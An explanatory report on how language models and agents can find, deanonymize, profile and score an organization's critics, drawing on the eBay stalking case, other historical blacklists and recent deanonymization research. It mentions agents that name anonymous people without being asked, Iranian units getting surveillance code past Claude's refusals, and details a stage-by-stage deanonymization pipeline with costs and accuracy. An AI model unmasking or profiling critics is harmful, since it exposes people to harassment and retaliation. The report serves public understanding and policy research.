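# Language models as tools for profiling and escalating against an organization's critics

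## What does profiling and escalating against critics involve, and what can a language model do in it?

Most large organizations monitor what people say about them. Some also keep files on those people, and a few have used the files to pressure them. For decades this was slow, because an employee had to read the articles, look up the authors and write a memo. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of this work.

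A critic is a person or group, such as a journalist, activist, customer, researcher or employee, that objects publicly or internally to what an organization does. A profile is a file on one person that combines facts, inferences and sometimes scores from several sources. An organization escalates when it responds to a critic more forcefully, for example by going beyond a reply to file complaints, take legal action, contact the critic's employer or the police, or harass the critic.

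The work has five steps: finding criticism, identifying its author, building a profile, scoring or ranking the person, and acting. Much of the information used is open-source intelligence, which anyone can gather from public or purchasable sources without hacking or secret access.

### Language models, agents and older monitoring software

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives generating, translating and summarizing text as typical tasks. During training, software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input, until the model has picked up the patterns in a very large collection of text, so nobody has to write out rules for each task. Users then type instructions in ordinary language, and the same model can summarize a contract, sort a thousand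 customer reviews by grievance, or write a computer program.

An agent is a model with tools and some freedom to use them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as an AI that makes plans, works through multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or using websites, with little or no human oversight. A chatbot without tools can answer only from its training and what the user pastes in. An agent can run a search, open the results, find that two of them disagree and search again.

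Older monitoring software did much less. *Social Media Monitoring Tools* (Grizāne, Isupova and Vorteil, 2022) reviewed eight commercial products for a NATO research center a few months before ChatGPT came out. Most relied on Boolean search, which returns whatever matches keywords joined with AND, OR and NOT. Users could also set alerts for new posts. The products rated the sentiment of texts too, but crudely. They had trouble telling which side of a political conflict an author was against, and the word "war" could be enough to mark a text as negative. One commentator in Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, complained that keyword tools lose the context that separates a threat from a conversation about a video game. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, found that the machine-learning monitors sold to schools tended to misread humor, sarcasm and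 slang. *Mixed Messages*, an earlier policy paper, faulted policymakers for assuming that software could do on a large scale the nuanced reading that people do on a small one.

Language models weaken that objection, because a user can ask in plain words whom a post criticizes and why, and the answer will draw on the whole text. The answer may still be wrong. The Just Security article noted that language models might improve the tools, or that vendors might merely sell them as an improvement. Meltwater, whose product was among the eight in the 2022 review, now advertises language models that find mentions of a client and understand their context, but this claim includes no measure of accuracy.

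### One newsletter, five steps

Take an invented company, Halvern, which makes refrigerators for restaurants, and an invented newsletter for repair technicians with eleven hundred subscribers. Its writer signs as "Cold Chain" and has reported that Halvern's compressors fail early. (The set-up borrows from a real case, that of eBay, whose employees harassed the couple behind a small e-commerce newsletter in 2019, without a language model.)

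To find the criticism, someone in Halvern's communications department would once have set up a keyword alert and skimmed the results each morning. The alert misses an issue that mentions only "the big Ohio manufacturer", and it mixes the rest in with many job advertisements. A model can read every issue in full, pick out the passages about Halvern, and summarize what each one alleges and on what evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based operation, probably a contractor with government clients, that did something similar with foreign press coverage of China. The operators put 15 to 30 or more articles a day through Claude, Anthropic's model, and had it score them for political sensitivity and write briefings for officials.

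Cold Chain is a pseudonym, so Halvern now needs the writer's real name. Finding the real identity behind a pseudonymous account is called deanonymization. An investigator would have searched the back issues for stray details, such as a trade show in Columbus or a complaint about a former boss, and compared them with public records. That takes hours, and few companies would have paid for it over a newsletter this small. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used an agent to do this kind of work. A model first condensed a person's posts into a summary of stated and inferred facts. The agent then searched the web, cross-checked what it found and either named someone or declined to guess. This took minutes and cost $1 to $4 per profile. A skilled investigator would have recognized the same clues, but the agent greatly reduced the price of finding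 someone, which had been most of the protection for a writer like Cold Chain.

Once Halvern's security staff have a critic's name, they can add to the file. In the past, they might have ordered a background report, printed out social media pages and asked a regional manager for gossip. They could also have bought records from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data about people who are not its customers. Some of this data is intimate. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) points out that the online advertising trade constantly collects people's locations, and that police and intelligence agencies increasingly draw on such data. A model can take all this material in any format and sort it under headings such as employers, relatives, income and politics.

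Some entries will be facts and others guesses. An old staff page shows that Cold Chain used to work for a Halvern dealer. A joke about a late mortgage payment is recorded as "financial stress". Models still produce false statements at times, as Bengio and colleagues note in the safety report, and a false entry in the file looks just like a true one. Anthropic caught one user doing this kind of inference in bulk, on an account it links to S2T, a commercial surveillance vendor. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time, from people in Iran and the Persian Gulf region. Claude returned each poster's demographic group, location and political leanings, with a confidence rating for every finding.

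An organization needs scores once it has a hundred files and somebody has to decide whom to deal with first. Staff used to settle that in a spreadsheet or a meeting. A model can score every file against the same written criteria. It might give Cold Chain 3 out of 10 for reach and 8 for hostility, with the note "freelances for two of our distributors". The scores only combine Halvern's own criteria with whatever guesses are in the file, though they look like measurements. They are also easy to mistake for threat assessment, the security practice of judging whether a particular person is likely to commit violence. Cold Chain's hostility score reflects its writer's anger about compressors and has no bearing on violence.

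In one of Anthropic's cases, an operation aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to pick out people who might be easier to target because of financial stress, separation from their families or disillusionment. Another operation, which compiled dossiers on religious leaders and diaspora figures across Asia, used a template with a heading for exploitable leverage.

Finally, Halvern can simply answer the article. It can also send Cold Chain a lawyer's letter, complain to the two distributors, call the police, or get people to harass the writer at home. A model can draft all the letters and talking points that staff used to write by hand, tailoring each to the file, and an agent with an email account could in principle send them as well.

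A language model can play only a small part in profiling and escalating against critics. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports on a campaign to silence critics at home and abroad. The user described dozens of tactics, including abusive complaints against dissidents' social media accounts, forged documents and the impersonation of US officials. Hundreds of staff carried out the campaign itself, using thousands of fake accounts and AI models run on the operators' own machines.

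These real cases involve states, their contractors and a surveillance vendor. They show that a model can do the work, but none involves a company like Halvern using a model on its own critics.

### Analyst, programmer and writer

A language model can do three jobs in profiling and escalating against critics. One is analysis, which means reading text and reporting what is in it. According to Anthropic, a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that once had many teams of analysts is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

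A model used as a programmer builds the tools and may never see a profile. A single consultant in Mali used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service, but Claude did not analyze the resulting dossiers. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) examines this use in particular because models can produce both code and system designs, and it cites an earlier warning that models could lower the cost of mass surveillance. At Halvern, an employee who has never programmed could ask for a script that downloads each new issue and updates the file.

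A language model can draft an operation's text. An operator who spoke no Arabic was trying to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters, and used Claude to write messages in Syrian dialect and translate the replies as they came in.

These jobs should be considered separately because some reveal more about the user's purpose than others. Asking a model to rate a named journalist's loyalty makes that purpose clear, while asking for help with a faulty database does not. Anthropic saw this with two Iranian surveillance units. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling, but the company's safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software.

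Where the model runs also matters. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can see misuse and cut off the user. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where its maker cannot see how it is used. Bengio and colleagues stress in the safety report that a developer who has published a model's weights cannot recall them, and that users can remove the safeguards more easily than on a hosted model. Users also give up little capability by choosing an open-weight model. In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues put these models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the skill.

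The Malian platform involved both kinds. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's part in the design work, but the finished system ran on local models at the customer's premises, so the ban did not affect it. The evidence also skews toward hosted models. Anthropic and OpenAI could describe their cases because the users relied on hosted models, whereas no provider would have anything to report if Halvern ran an open-weight model in its own server room.

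### Legitimate uses of the same steps

Each of the five steps can also be part of legitimate work. Halvern's customer service department should find Cold Chain's article, work out which compressor it concerns and answer it. According to Grizāne and colleagues, businesses have ordinary reasons to monitor social media, such as learning how customers receive a product. A customer who wants a refund will also expect the company to find out who they are and keep a record.

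Protecting staff from violence is another such use. If somebody posts that they will be waiting in Halvern's parking lot with a gun, the security team should quickly find out who it is. Even the Brennan Center, a frequent critic of social media monitoring, accepts that public posts containing specific, credible threats can by themselves justify an FBI investigation.

Journalists unmask anonymous accounts and build files on executives. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, recommends they use search tools that turn a plain-language request into a precise query. In due diligence, a bank or buyer checks the people on the other side of a deal before signing, and often produces a profile of them with a risk rating.

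Academic researchers carry out these steps to learn what is possible. Lermen and colleagues built a working deanonymization agent but did not publish its prompts or settings. They did not test it on truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit accounts, but they did re-identify several scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had released.

These activities differ from the abuse in purpose, target, secrecy and consequences for the person. Purpose matters most. Halvern may study the article to fix the compressor or to stop the articles. The choice of target often reveals the purpose. The man in the parking lot is in a file because of what he threatened to do, while Cold Chain is in one because of an opinion about refrigerators. Anthropic draws its line partly by target. Its usage policy, which sets rules for how customers may use its models, bans profiling, scoring and building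 dossiers on activists, journalists and political dissidents.

Secrecy matters because Cold Chain cannot correct the entry about financial stress without knowing that it exists. But secrecy alone is weak evidence of abuse, since reporters and detectives also work in secret for a time. Harm alone is weak evidence too. A refused loan or a newspaper exposé can hurt a person as badly as a call to their employer, and the bank or newspaper may have good grounds for it. The clearest abuse has all four marks: the file is secret, its subject was targeted for objecting, it was compiled to make them stop, and it is then used to harm them.

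A lot of real monitoring is harder to classify. The American Prospect (2026) reported on private intelligence firms that sell dossiers on critics of AI data centers. Their analysts argued for surveilling "online chatter" because movements start there and can quickly spiral out of control. The stated purpose is safety, but monitoring that broad also covers people who have threatened nobody.

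## How did organizations do this before language models?

A few cases of profiling by hand reached courts, regulators or investigative reporters, whose records show who did what and roughly how long it took. The fullest record is of the case involving the online marketplace eBay. The others involve the agrochemical company Monsanto, a public relations firm called v-Fluence, and the Consulting Association, which ran a blacklist for British building firms. Three of the four cases were over before ChatGPT existed. v-Fluence still kept its profiles in 2024, but it had begun profiling years earlier, and the reporters who exposed it described no use of a language model.

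### eBay and the Steiners

Ina and David Steiner run EcommerceBytes, a newsletter about online marketplaces, from Natick, Massachusetts. She reports and edits, and he publishes. eBay's senior executives read it closely and resented it. The *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2024) from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, in which eBay admitted to a statement of facts, includes some of the executives' messages. In March 2019 the chief communications officer wanted to "blow her site up". In April, after an article on the chief executive's pay, the same officer wrote that "we are going to crush this lady". In May the newsletter reported that the chief executive had commissioned a replica of a New York bar on eBay's campus, and within hours the communications officer wrote to a public relations consultant.

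The consultant had suggested milder measures, either promoting friendly content to push the newsletter down in search results or closing the couple's eBay accounts for breaking the terms of use. eBay did neither, and the matter moved to its security division under Jim Baugh. A senior vice president had told Baugh to leave the Steiners alone, but the communications chief wanted Baugh as an adviser. On August 1, about half an hour after Ina Steiner published a piece on eBay's lawsuit against Amazon, the chief executive texted the communications chief that if they were ever going to "take her down", now was the time. Six days later, the communications chief told Baugh "I want to see ashes" when Baugh asked whether neutralizing the website within two weeks would be enough.

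Baugh's division already included a Global Intelligence Center, whose analysts kept a list of "persons of interest", customers and sellers who had threatened violence. In *Affidavit*, the FBI's sworn case for the first arrests, Wilson (2020) described how Baugh used this office against the Steiners. At one meeting he played a scene from a 1988 comedy in which friends send a football coach a stream of unwanted deliveries, and asked the analysts for ideas of their own. They sent live spiders, cockroaches, a book on surviving the death of a spouse, a bloody pig mask and a funeral wreath to the couple's home, and pornography in David Steiner's name to the neighbors.

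Meanwhile Stephanie Popp, in effect Baugh's chief of staff, posed on Twitter as an angry eBay seller. She sent Ina Steiner abuse and threats, then published the couple's home address. Baugh flew to Boston with David Harville, another security director, and Veronica Zea, a contract analyst. They followed the Steiners around Natick and tried to put a GPS tracker on their car. The car was locked in the garage, so Harville bought tools to break in.

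The threats were also part of what prosecutors call the "White Knight Strategy". Once the Steiners were frightened enough, Brian Gilbert, a retired police captain who worked for eBay, would phone them and offer the company's help in finding whoever was responsible. The group hoped the Steiners would be grateful and would help with a problem its analysts had failed to solve.

"Fidomaster" was a pseudonymous user who mocked eBay on Twitter and in the comments under Ina Steiner's articles. In February, a communications employee asked the security team for "some intel" on him. The analysts reported in March that he was an anonymous Twitter user who posted negative things about eBay, which was already known. In July, Baugh made finding him a top priority. One analyst drew up a list of theories, and Baugh used a fake account to try to trick him into revealing himself. As Wilson recounted, the analysts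 never found evidence that the Steiners were working with Fidomaster, but Baugh stayed convinced that Fidomaster was one of the Steiners, probably David, and told the communications chief so as if it were fact. One stated purpose of the Boston trip was to prove it.

The trip ended the campaign. On August 18 David Steiner photographed the license plate of a car that was following him, and three days later a Natick detective came to the team's hotel and asked for Zea. Police had also traced a prepaid card, used to send the couple unordered pizza, to a supermarket in Santa Clara, California, near eBay's headquarters. Gilbert went to the police and lied. The group discussed blaming the card on someone from the real persons-of-interest list, then deleted messages from their phones.

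All seven people charged pleaded guilty, and none of the executives was among them. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts lists six of the sentences in *eBay Inc. to Pay $3 Million in Connection with Corporate Cyberstalking Campaign*: 57 months in prison for Baugh, 24 for Harville, 18 for the security manager Philip Cooke and 12 for Popp, and a year's home confinement each for Zea and the analyst Stephanie Stockwell. Gilbert, who was gravely ill with cancer, was sentenced in July 2024 to time served, a year's probation and a $20,000 fine, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *7 former eBay employees charged in harassment campaign against journalists*.

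Prosecutors charged eBay itself with six felonies, including stalking, witness tampering and obstruction. They agreed to defer the case for three years in return for eBay's admissions, an outside compliance monitor and a $3 million penalty, the legal maximum. eBay had fired its communications chief and had let its chief executive resign with public praise and more than $40 million in severance.

The Steiners' civil suit cost the company much more. The parties reached a settlement in February 2026, but it collapsed in June, and they signed a new one in July that ended the case. *eBay will pay nearly $50 million* (Willingham, 2026) reports that the couple will receive $48.7 million. eBay will pay $46.15 million of that and three former executives the rest, including $2 million from Devin Wenig, the former chief executive. Another $7 million will go to charity. The Steiners remain free to talk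 about what happened.

### Monsanto's scores

Monsanto took a calmer, more ordinary approach when it needed the European Commission to renew approval of its weedkiller glyphosate, which is used in Roundup. BDK Advokati's *CNIL refuses to let Monsanto off the hook*, a law firm's summary of the case, traces Monsanto's list to a 2013 agreement with the public relations company FleishmanHillard. The agency built a file on more than 200 French and European politicians, journalists, activists, scientists and farmers. Each entry held contact details, a rank from 1 to 5 reflecting the person's influence, credibility and support for Monsanto, and a box for other comments.

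Such scores make it easy for a campaign to pick out a journalist with high influence and middling support, who may be worth meeting, and skip a farmer with little influence. The list covered possible allies as well as critics, and its known purpose was to decide whom to lobby, which is much milder than mailing someone cockroaches. But the people on it did not know that a company was grading them. The press revealed the file in May 2019, and seven of those listed complained to the French data protection regulator, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker. The regulator fined Monsanto €400,000 in 2021 for failings that included not informing the people on the list.

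Bayer, which had bought Monsanto in 2018, disputed the fine. Newman (2021), in *Bayer contests Monsanto's 'data controller' definition in French GDPR probe*, reported Bayer's argument that the consultancy had collected the data and that Monsanto was therefore not the party obliged to tell anyone. The objection reflects how the work was divided, since the consultancy did the reading and typing to produce the scores Monsanto wanted.

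Press accounts put the number of people on lists like the French file at close to 1,500 across the European Union.

### v-Fluence's profiles

Jay Byrne, a former communications director at Monsanto, founded v-Fluence in Missouri in 2001. The firm says its services include "intelligence gathering" and "proprietary data mining". An investigation led by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2024) found that the firm ran an invitation-only website, Bonus Eventus, with profiles of more than 500 people and 3,000 organizations critical of pesticides or genetically modified crops. About 1,000 people had access, including agrochemical executives and government officials from several countries. Some listed members told reporters they had never signed up.

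Lighthouse Reports' *Defend or be damned* describes profiles that covered much more than people's views on farming, including home addresses, house values and the names of children. A London professor's profile covered an affair and his wife's mental illness and death. A scientist's profile included a traffic violation from 33 years earlier. Many profiles had a "Criticisms" section, often drawn from people with ties to the chemical industry.

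The profiles were also careless. The scientist's profile listed an old address and a cell phone number with the last digit wrong. The food writer Mark Bittman said his 2,000-word profile was full of "mistakes and lies". In India, some little-known researchers seem to have been profiled just because they signed a petition.

Public money paid for part of this. The US Agency for International Development funded a research institute that promotes modified crops in poorer countries. Between about 2013 and 2019, the institute paid v-Fluence a little over $400,000 for work that included monitoring critics and building the website.

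Lighthouse Reports also described a case from February 2019, when Byrne's newsletter warned members about a conference planned for Nairobi. The newsletter called the speakers "anti-science critics" and linked to a profile of the organizer. A day later, a prominent Kenyan member emailed agrochemical employees and US officials about the need to "strategize". Within days, the African Development Bank withdrew its funding. The bank said it did so after Syngenta, another pesticide maker, complained that the event was one-sided. The timing suggests a connection, but the documents do not show that a profile influenced the bank's decision, and Byrne denied any part in the loss of funding.

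Byrne also rejected the wider findings, calling the reporters' claims "grossly misleading." He said v-Fluence collects, analyzes and reports information and does no unethical or illegal outreach. Gillam, Gibbs and Debre reported in *Profiling of pesticide industry opponents halted after company practices exposed* that the firm nevertheless closed the profile service after the story ran.

### The Consulting Association

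The British case is the oldest of the four and affected people's lives most clearly. From 1993 to 2009, Ian Kerr ran the Consulting Association for more than 40 construction companies from an office in Droitwich, England, where he kept a card index. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, raided the office in February 2009 and found cards on 3,213 people.

A card typically held a worker's name, date of birth, National Insurance number and trade, followed by dated remarks from managers at the member firms. Many remarks concerned union activity, and others recorded that someone had complained about safety on a site. Some files also contained press cuttings or notes on a person's politics and relatives. A few were long, such as the 36-page file on Dave Smith, an engineer and union safety representative.

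A company that was hiring sent in its applicants' names, and the office checked them against the cards in the index. If a name matched, Kerr telephoned a designated contact at the firm and read out the entry. Members paid £3,000 a year plus £2.20 for each name. The worker heard only that there was no job, or started work and lost the job after a few days on site. Workers had no way to correct a remark on their card, even though it might have been wrong or malicious.

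Some skilled electricians and engineers went years with little work in their trade, often during building booms. They learned why only when the regulator let them see their files. Kerr paid a £5,000 fine for failing to register as a holder of personal data. In 2016 a group of large contractors apologized and paid compensation, including more than £10 million to 256 workers represented by the union Unite.

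### People and time at each step

The eBay record is detailed enough to count the people involved. For the other organizations, published accounts give the number of files but seldom the hours worked, so the labor has to be estimated from the output.

| Step | eBay | Monsanto | v-Fluence | Consulting Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding criticism | One analyst, later a second, on call day and night from July 2019 | Agency staff, number not reported | Firm's own staff, over many years | Managers at 40-odd firms, alongside their normal jobs |
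| Identifying the author | No work for the Steiners; about six months for Fidomaster, without success | Little: mostly public figures | Little: mostly public critics | None: employers had the names |
| Building the profile | Communications staff and a consultant, under four weeks | More than 200 files | More than 500 people and 3,000 organizations | 3,213 cards, filled in over 16 years or more |
| Scoring | One or two analysts, a few days | Up to three judgments per person, so perhaps 600 | None reported | None: having a card was enough |
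| Acting | Seven people, about three weeks | Lobbyists, number not reported | Members of the network, within days | One telephone call |

eBay's last step was by far the most expensive. Seven people over three working weeks comes to about a hundred working days if they did little else, and at least three more analysts joined the planning meetings. Flights, hire cars and rooms at the Ritz-Carlton came on top. All of this went into one newsletter run by a married couple.

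eBay kept a persons-of-interest list for threat assessment, but its ranking could hardly be called scoring. While the team was in Boston, Baugh had an analyst, with one message, put the Steiners at the top and write that they had threatened eBay's staff. "Make it up," he told her, because he wanted a document to show the police if they stopped the team's car.

v-Fluence spent its effort on the profiles. At one working day each, 500 personal profiles would occupy one employee for more than two years, before anyone started on the organizations. The federal money came to something like $65,000 a year, about enough for one salary, though the firm had other clients and a nonprofit linked to Byrne and Monsanto had compiled early versions of the profiles.

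The Consulting Association paid almost nothing for labor because site managers across an industry supplied the remarks on its cards. Its £2.20 fee is in the same range as the cost per profile of Lermen and colleagues' agent. But the fee only covered looking up a card that other people had already written, and a worker without a card was safe.

### What held the work back

Labor was the main limit on finding critics and building profiles. Somebody had to stay up to take screenshots of Ina Steiner's posts and write 2,000 words about Mark Bittman. eBay could put that much work into one newsletter, but it could hardly have done so for every blog that annoyed an executive. The pesticide companies and the builders shared the cost, which works only when many firms dislike the same people. A language model could have taken over most of what v-Fluence and FleishmanHillard did. It would have saved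 eBay less work, because so much of eBay's effort went into following the Steiners, buying things to send them, and concealing its involvement.

Identifying an anonymous critic took more skill than eBay had. The company had intelligence analysts, two former police captains and a large budget, but after half a year it still did not know who Fidomaster was, so Baugh guessed. The failure protected Fidomaster but made things worse for the Steiners, who were suspected of somebody else's mockery. Nobody can say whether one of today's agents would have found the right person, since that depends on what Fidomaster had revealed. v-Fluence failed to check its facts, and its profiles stayed online with errors in them.

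Staff reluctance did surprisingly little to stop eBay's campaign. The clearest objection on record before it began came from the senior vice president who told Baugh to stand down, and she was ready to let him proceed if the communications chief agreed. The rest of the team carried out its orders, which included mailing a funeral wreath to a stranger, though some may have hated doing it. An earlier plan to mail a threatening letter from Texas, so that nobody could connect it to eBay, was never carried out, but the court papers do not explain why.

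Three of those insiders later described the meetings to the FBI, and Wilson relied on them for much of his account of what happened in private. Baugh had also needed to convince his team that the leadership supported them, so he showed and forwarded the executives' texts. When eBay's investigators copied the communications chief's phones, his August messages with Baugh about the Steiners were gone, but prosecutors could still quote them. Receipts from the supermarket, the hardware store and the car rental desk provided much of the remaining evidence.

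Insiders or paperwork exposed the other operations too. A former manager in the building industry had spoken publicly about blacklisting before the regulator raided Kerr's office. The v-Fluence investigation began with a tip, and the reporters then used public spending records and emails released under freedom of information law, and interviewed dozens of people. The known cases are therefore a skewed sample. An operation with fewer staff, or more loyal ones, would have been harder to discover, and there is no way to tell from these four cases how many such operations there were.

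## How cheaply and how accurately can a language model identify and profile a critic?

In the cases that predate language models, organizations kept no files on most critics because researching each person took hours. Since 2023, several research groups have measured how much of that work a model can do. Trying to identify the person behind a pseudonymous account now costs a few dollars. Success rates vary far more than the price, from two in three accounts in one test to fewer than one in a thousand people in another.

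Researchers describe such results by recall, the share of identifiable people whom the system names correctly, and precision, the share of the names it gives that are right. If an agent examines 100 accounts whose owners it could identify, names a person for 50 of them and gets 45 right, its recall is 45% and its precision is 90%. An agent that gives a name only when the evidence is overwhelming will make few mistakes but miss many people, so precision usually rises as recall falls.

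### Matching an account to a person

Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They first removed names, handles, personal websites and anything else that would lead straight to the person in a search, but left in details such as universities, hobbies and the names of colleagues. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest, which works out to 67% recall at 90% precision. Each account cost $1 to $4 to process.

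The agent did less well in two smaller tests on Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 academics and misidentified five others. It also identified nine of 36 people who had asked a software careers forum to review their resumes, and made one mistake. Many of the 36 wrote about software in general and seldom mentioned an employer or a project, so the agent had little to search for.

The agent depended on web search systems the researchers could not inspect. To learn which part of the work a model improves, they built a second version with four fixed stages: extract, search, reason and calibrate.

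In the extract stage, a model reads an account's posts and lists what they reveal about the writer, such as a city, a trade, past jobs and interests. The search stage turns each list into an embedding, a long row of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Software then uses the embeddings to pull a shortlist of the closest candidates from a very large pool. In the reason stage, a model reads the shortlist and picks the likeliest candidate or none. In some of the tests, a more capable model then compared that candidate with the account in detail. The calibrate stage gives each match a confidence score, and the attacker discards every match below a chosen cut-off. Raising the cut-off increases precision but lowers recall.

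In their main test, Lermen and colleagues searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. For comparison, they adapted a well-known older method that two computer scientists had devised to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. At 99% precision, the older method found 0.1% of the people, while extraction and search with a language model found 4.4%. Adding the reason stage raised this to 45.1%. The reason stage, which most resembles an investigator comparing two files, therefore accounted for nearly all the gain.

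The method did much worse with less information. The researchers split the comments of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles each, one from the largest film forum and one from smaller film forums, and kept only the users' opinions of films. At 99% precision, the method correctly matched 2.8% of the pairs. About half of these users had discussed only one film in both profiles. At 90% precision, the method correctly matched 3% of users with one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more.

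A third test split users' Reddit histories into two halves separated by a year, and the method still matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. A critic who switches pseudonyms may therefore remain traceable through their job, town and lasting interests.

### Why real critics are harder to find

These test subjects were easier to identify than most people who write under a pseudonym. The Hacker News users had published their own LinkedIn addresses, so they had little reason to be careful about what else they revealed. Two halves of one Reddit account also resemble each other more than a person's official account resembles a secret one. Lermen and colleagues accept that, for these reasons, their recall figures may be too high. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary accounts, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess more wildly about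 them.

Precision can still collapse, because some accounts have no match to find. Cold Chain, the invented newsletter writer, may have no LinkedIn profile and no page on an employer's website. Any name the agent gives is then wrong. Lermen and colleagues express the effect in a formula, which in simpler letters is:

precision = (m × c) / (m × c + m × w + (1 − m) × f)

Here m is the share of accounts that have a match. Of these, the attacker names a share c correctly and a share w wrongly. Of the accounts without a match, the attacker names a share f anyway.

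As an invented example, suppose c is 50% and w and f are both 5%. Precision is then 91% if every account has a match, 50% if one in ten does, and 9% if one in a hundred does. The agent's rates are the same in all three cases, but precision falls because more of the accounts have no correct match to find.

An attacker can compensate by raising the cut-off for accepting a match. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their approach would still find about 9% of the matchable people at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is uncertain because it allows only about one wrong name per million unmatched accounts, and the test included 5,000 unmatched accounts, too few to measure so rare an error.

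The partly redacted Anthropic interviews are a more realistic test because the people in them were anonymous. Lermen and colleagues picked 33 scientists, out of 125, who had talked about their past research. The agent proposed names for 11, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. They had no answer key, so they compared each transcript with the person's public record.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews in the collection, which also covered creative work and other occupations. They could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%, compared with 27% for the chosen scientists. Selection probably explains much of the gap, because scientists have often published papers about the projects they describe, while most people's work leaves no similar public record.

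Wen and Li also wrote 822 artificial interviews based on people who had answered questions on Reddit under their real names. Because they knew who each interview was about, they could count errors exactly. The five best of 15 model set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the people. Two of those five used open-weight models, so an organization could get close to the best results without a hosted model. When Wen and Li replaced names, places and organizations with blanks, at least one model still identified the person in 85% of a sample of interviews where models had identified the person before.

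Search records gave the lowest success rate. EU law requires Google to share anonymized search data with competitors, and d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, tried to find 98,501 named people in a sample of that data. They used Google's Gemini model, and Google staff checked the matches. The team found 0.094% of its targets, or roughly 93 people. Each verified match took three hours of work, or €105, not including the cost of Gemini. Regulators had designed protections for this data to prevent such identification, whereas a critic's posts are public and unaltered.

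### Style, location and unrequested names

The attacks so far rely mostly on what people reveal about their lives, but a model can also recognize a writer directly. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (*Frontier models need only one text*, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a single text, with no web search or list of suspects, and asked who wrote it. The model identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that a 2020 machine-learning conference had never published. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year.

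A username doesn't reveal a person's real name, but it leads to their other posts. Fable's confidence estimates were also useful to an attacker, because guesses with a confidence of 25% or more were right 87% of the time.

This method works only on people with a lot of writing in the training data. Claude Opus 5.5, a sister model, did not identify the author of any of 91 stories by unknown writers. Cold Chain would be fairly safe from it if the newsletter were the writer's only published work. A well-known engineer who blogs under a real name and criticizes an employer under a pseudonym would be in much more danger. Desai and colleagues point out that deleting the blog would not help against existing models, which have already been trained.

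A language model can also use location data to identify a person. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) recruited 43 people in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone signals around their real homes and workplaces. An agent inferred each person's home and work addresses from the signals, looked up what kind of building the home was, and searched public directories and company websites for a matching resident.

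The researchers checked manually and found that 25 of the 43 were identifiable from public sources. The agent named 18 of them, and each attempt cost $2.24 and took 17 minutes on average. It also gave a wrong name for one of the 16 people whom nobody could have identified. The design was cautious, and an agent with lower standards of proof would presumably name more people in apartment buildings but also get more names wrong. Real broker data is messier than the simulation, but it also records gyms, clubs and clinics.

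Some agents identify people without being asked to. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents an ordinary analytical task with a set of anonymous records and a second set containing overlapping clues. Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. If a Halvern employee trying to understand the complaints asked a model to compare the newsletter with a list of former dealer staff, the answer might include Cold Chain's name.

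The same researchers gave a Gemini agent 40 search histories released by the internet company AOL in 2006, and confirmed 10 identities. They had chosen the 40 from about 1.6 million because each repeatedly referred to the same places, jobs or hobbies. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works on the average user, but an organization investigating one talkative critic doesn't need it to work on most people.

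### From guessed attributes to dossiers

Much of this research grew out of the simpler question of how much a model can infer about people from their posts. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 Reddit profiles and had nine models guess eight attributes, including age, income, location and relationship status. One user had complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 placed the user in Melbourne, where drivers make that maneuver.

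The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers and 240 times their speed. The researchers scored the guesses against their own reading of the profiles, which had taken them about 112 hours. The 85% therefore measures agreement with careful human readers, who may have misjudged details such as income.

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that infers complete profiles from people's online posts. One agent plans the work, a second fetches posts, a third extracts personal details, and a fourth removes duplicates and contradictions. A profile costs $0.59 and takes about 30 seconds, while a human investigator would need roughly an hour. The system extracted an average of 86 details per active Reddit user. More than half were sensitive details that didn't identify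 anyone, such as health problems or family conflicts.

On Twitter, where the details could be checked against public biographies, 82% to 91% were right, depending on the model and the group of users. At 90% accuracy, a file with 86 entries would contain eight or nine wrong ones.

Du and colleagues also took the ten Reddit users who looked most identifiable and entered their details into LinkedIn's search filters, which left fewer than five candidates for each. Location, occupation, education and gender alone left a single candidate for one user.

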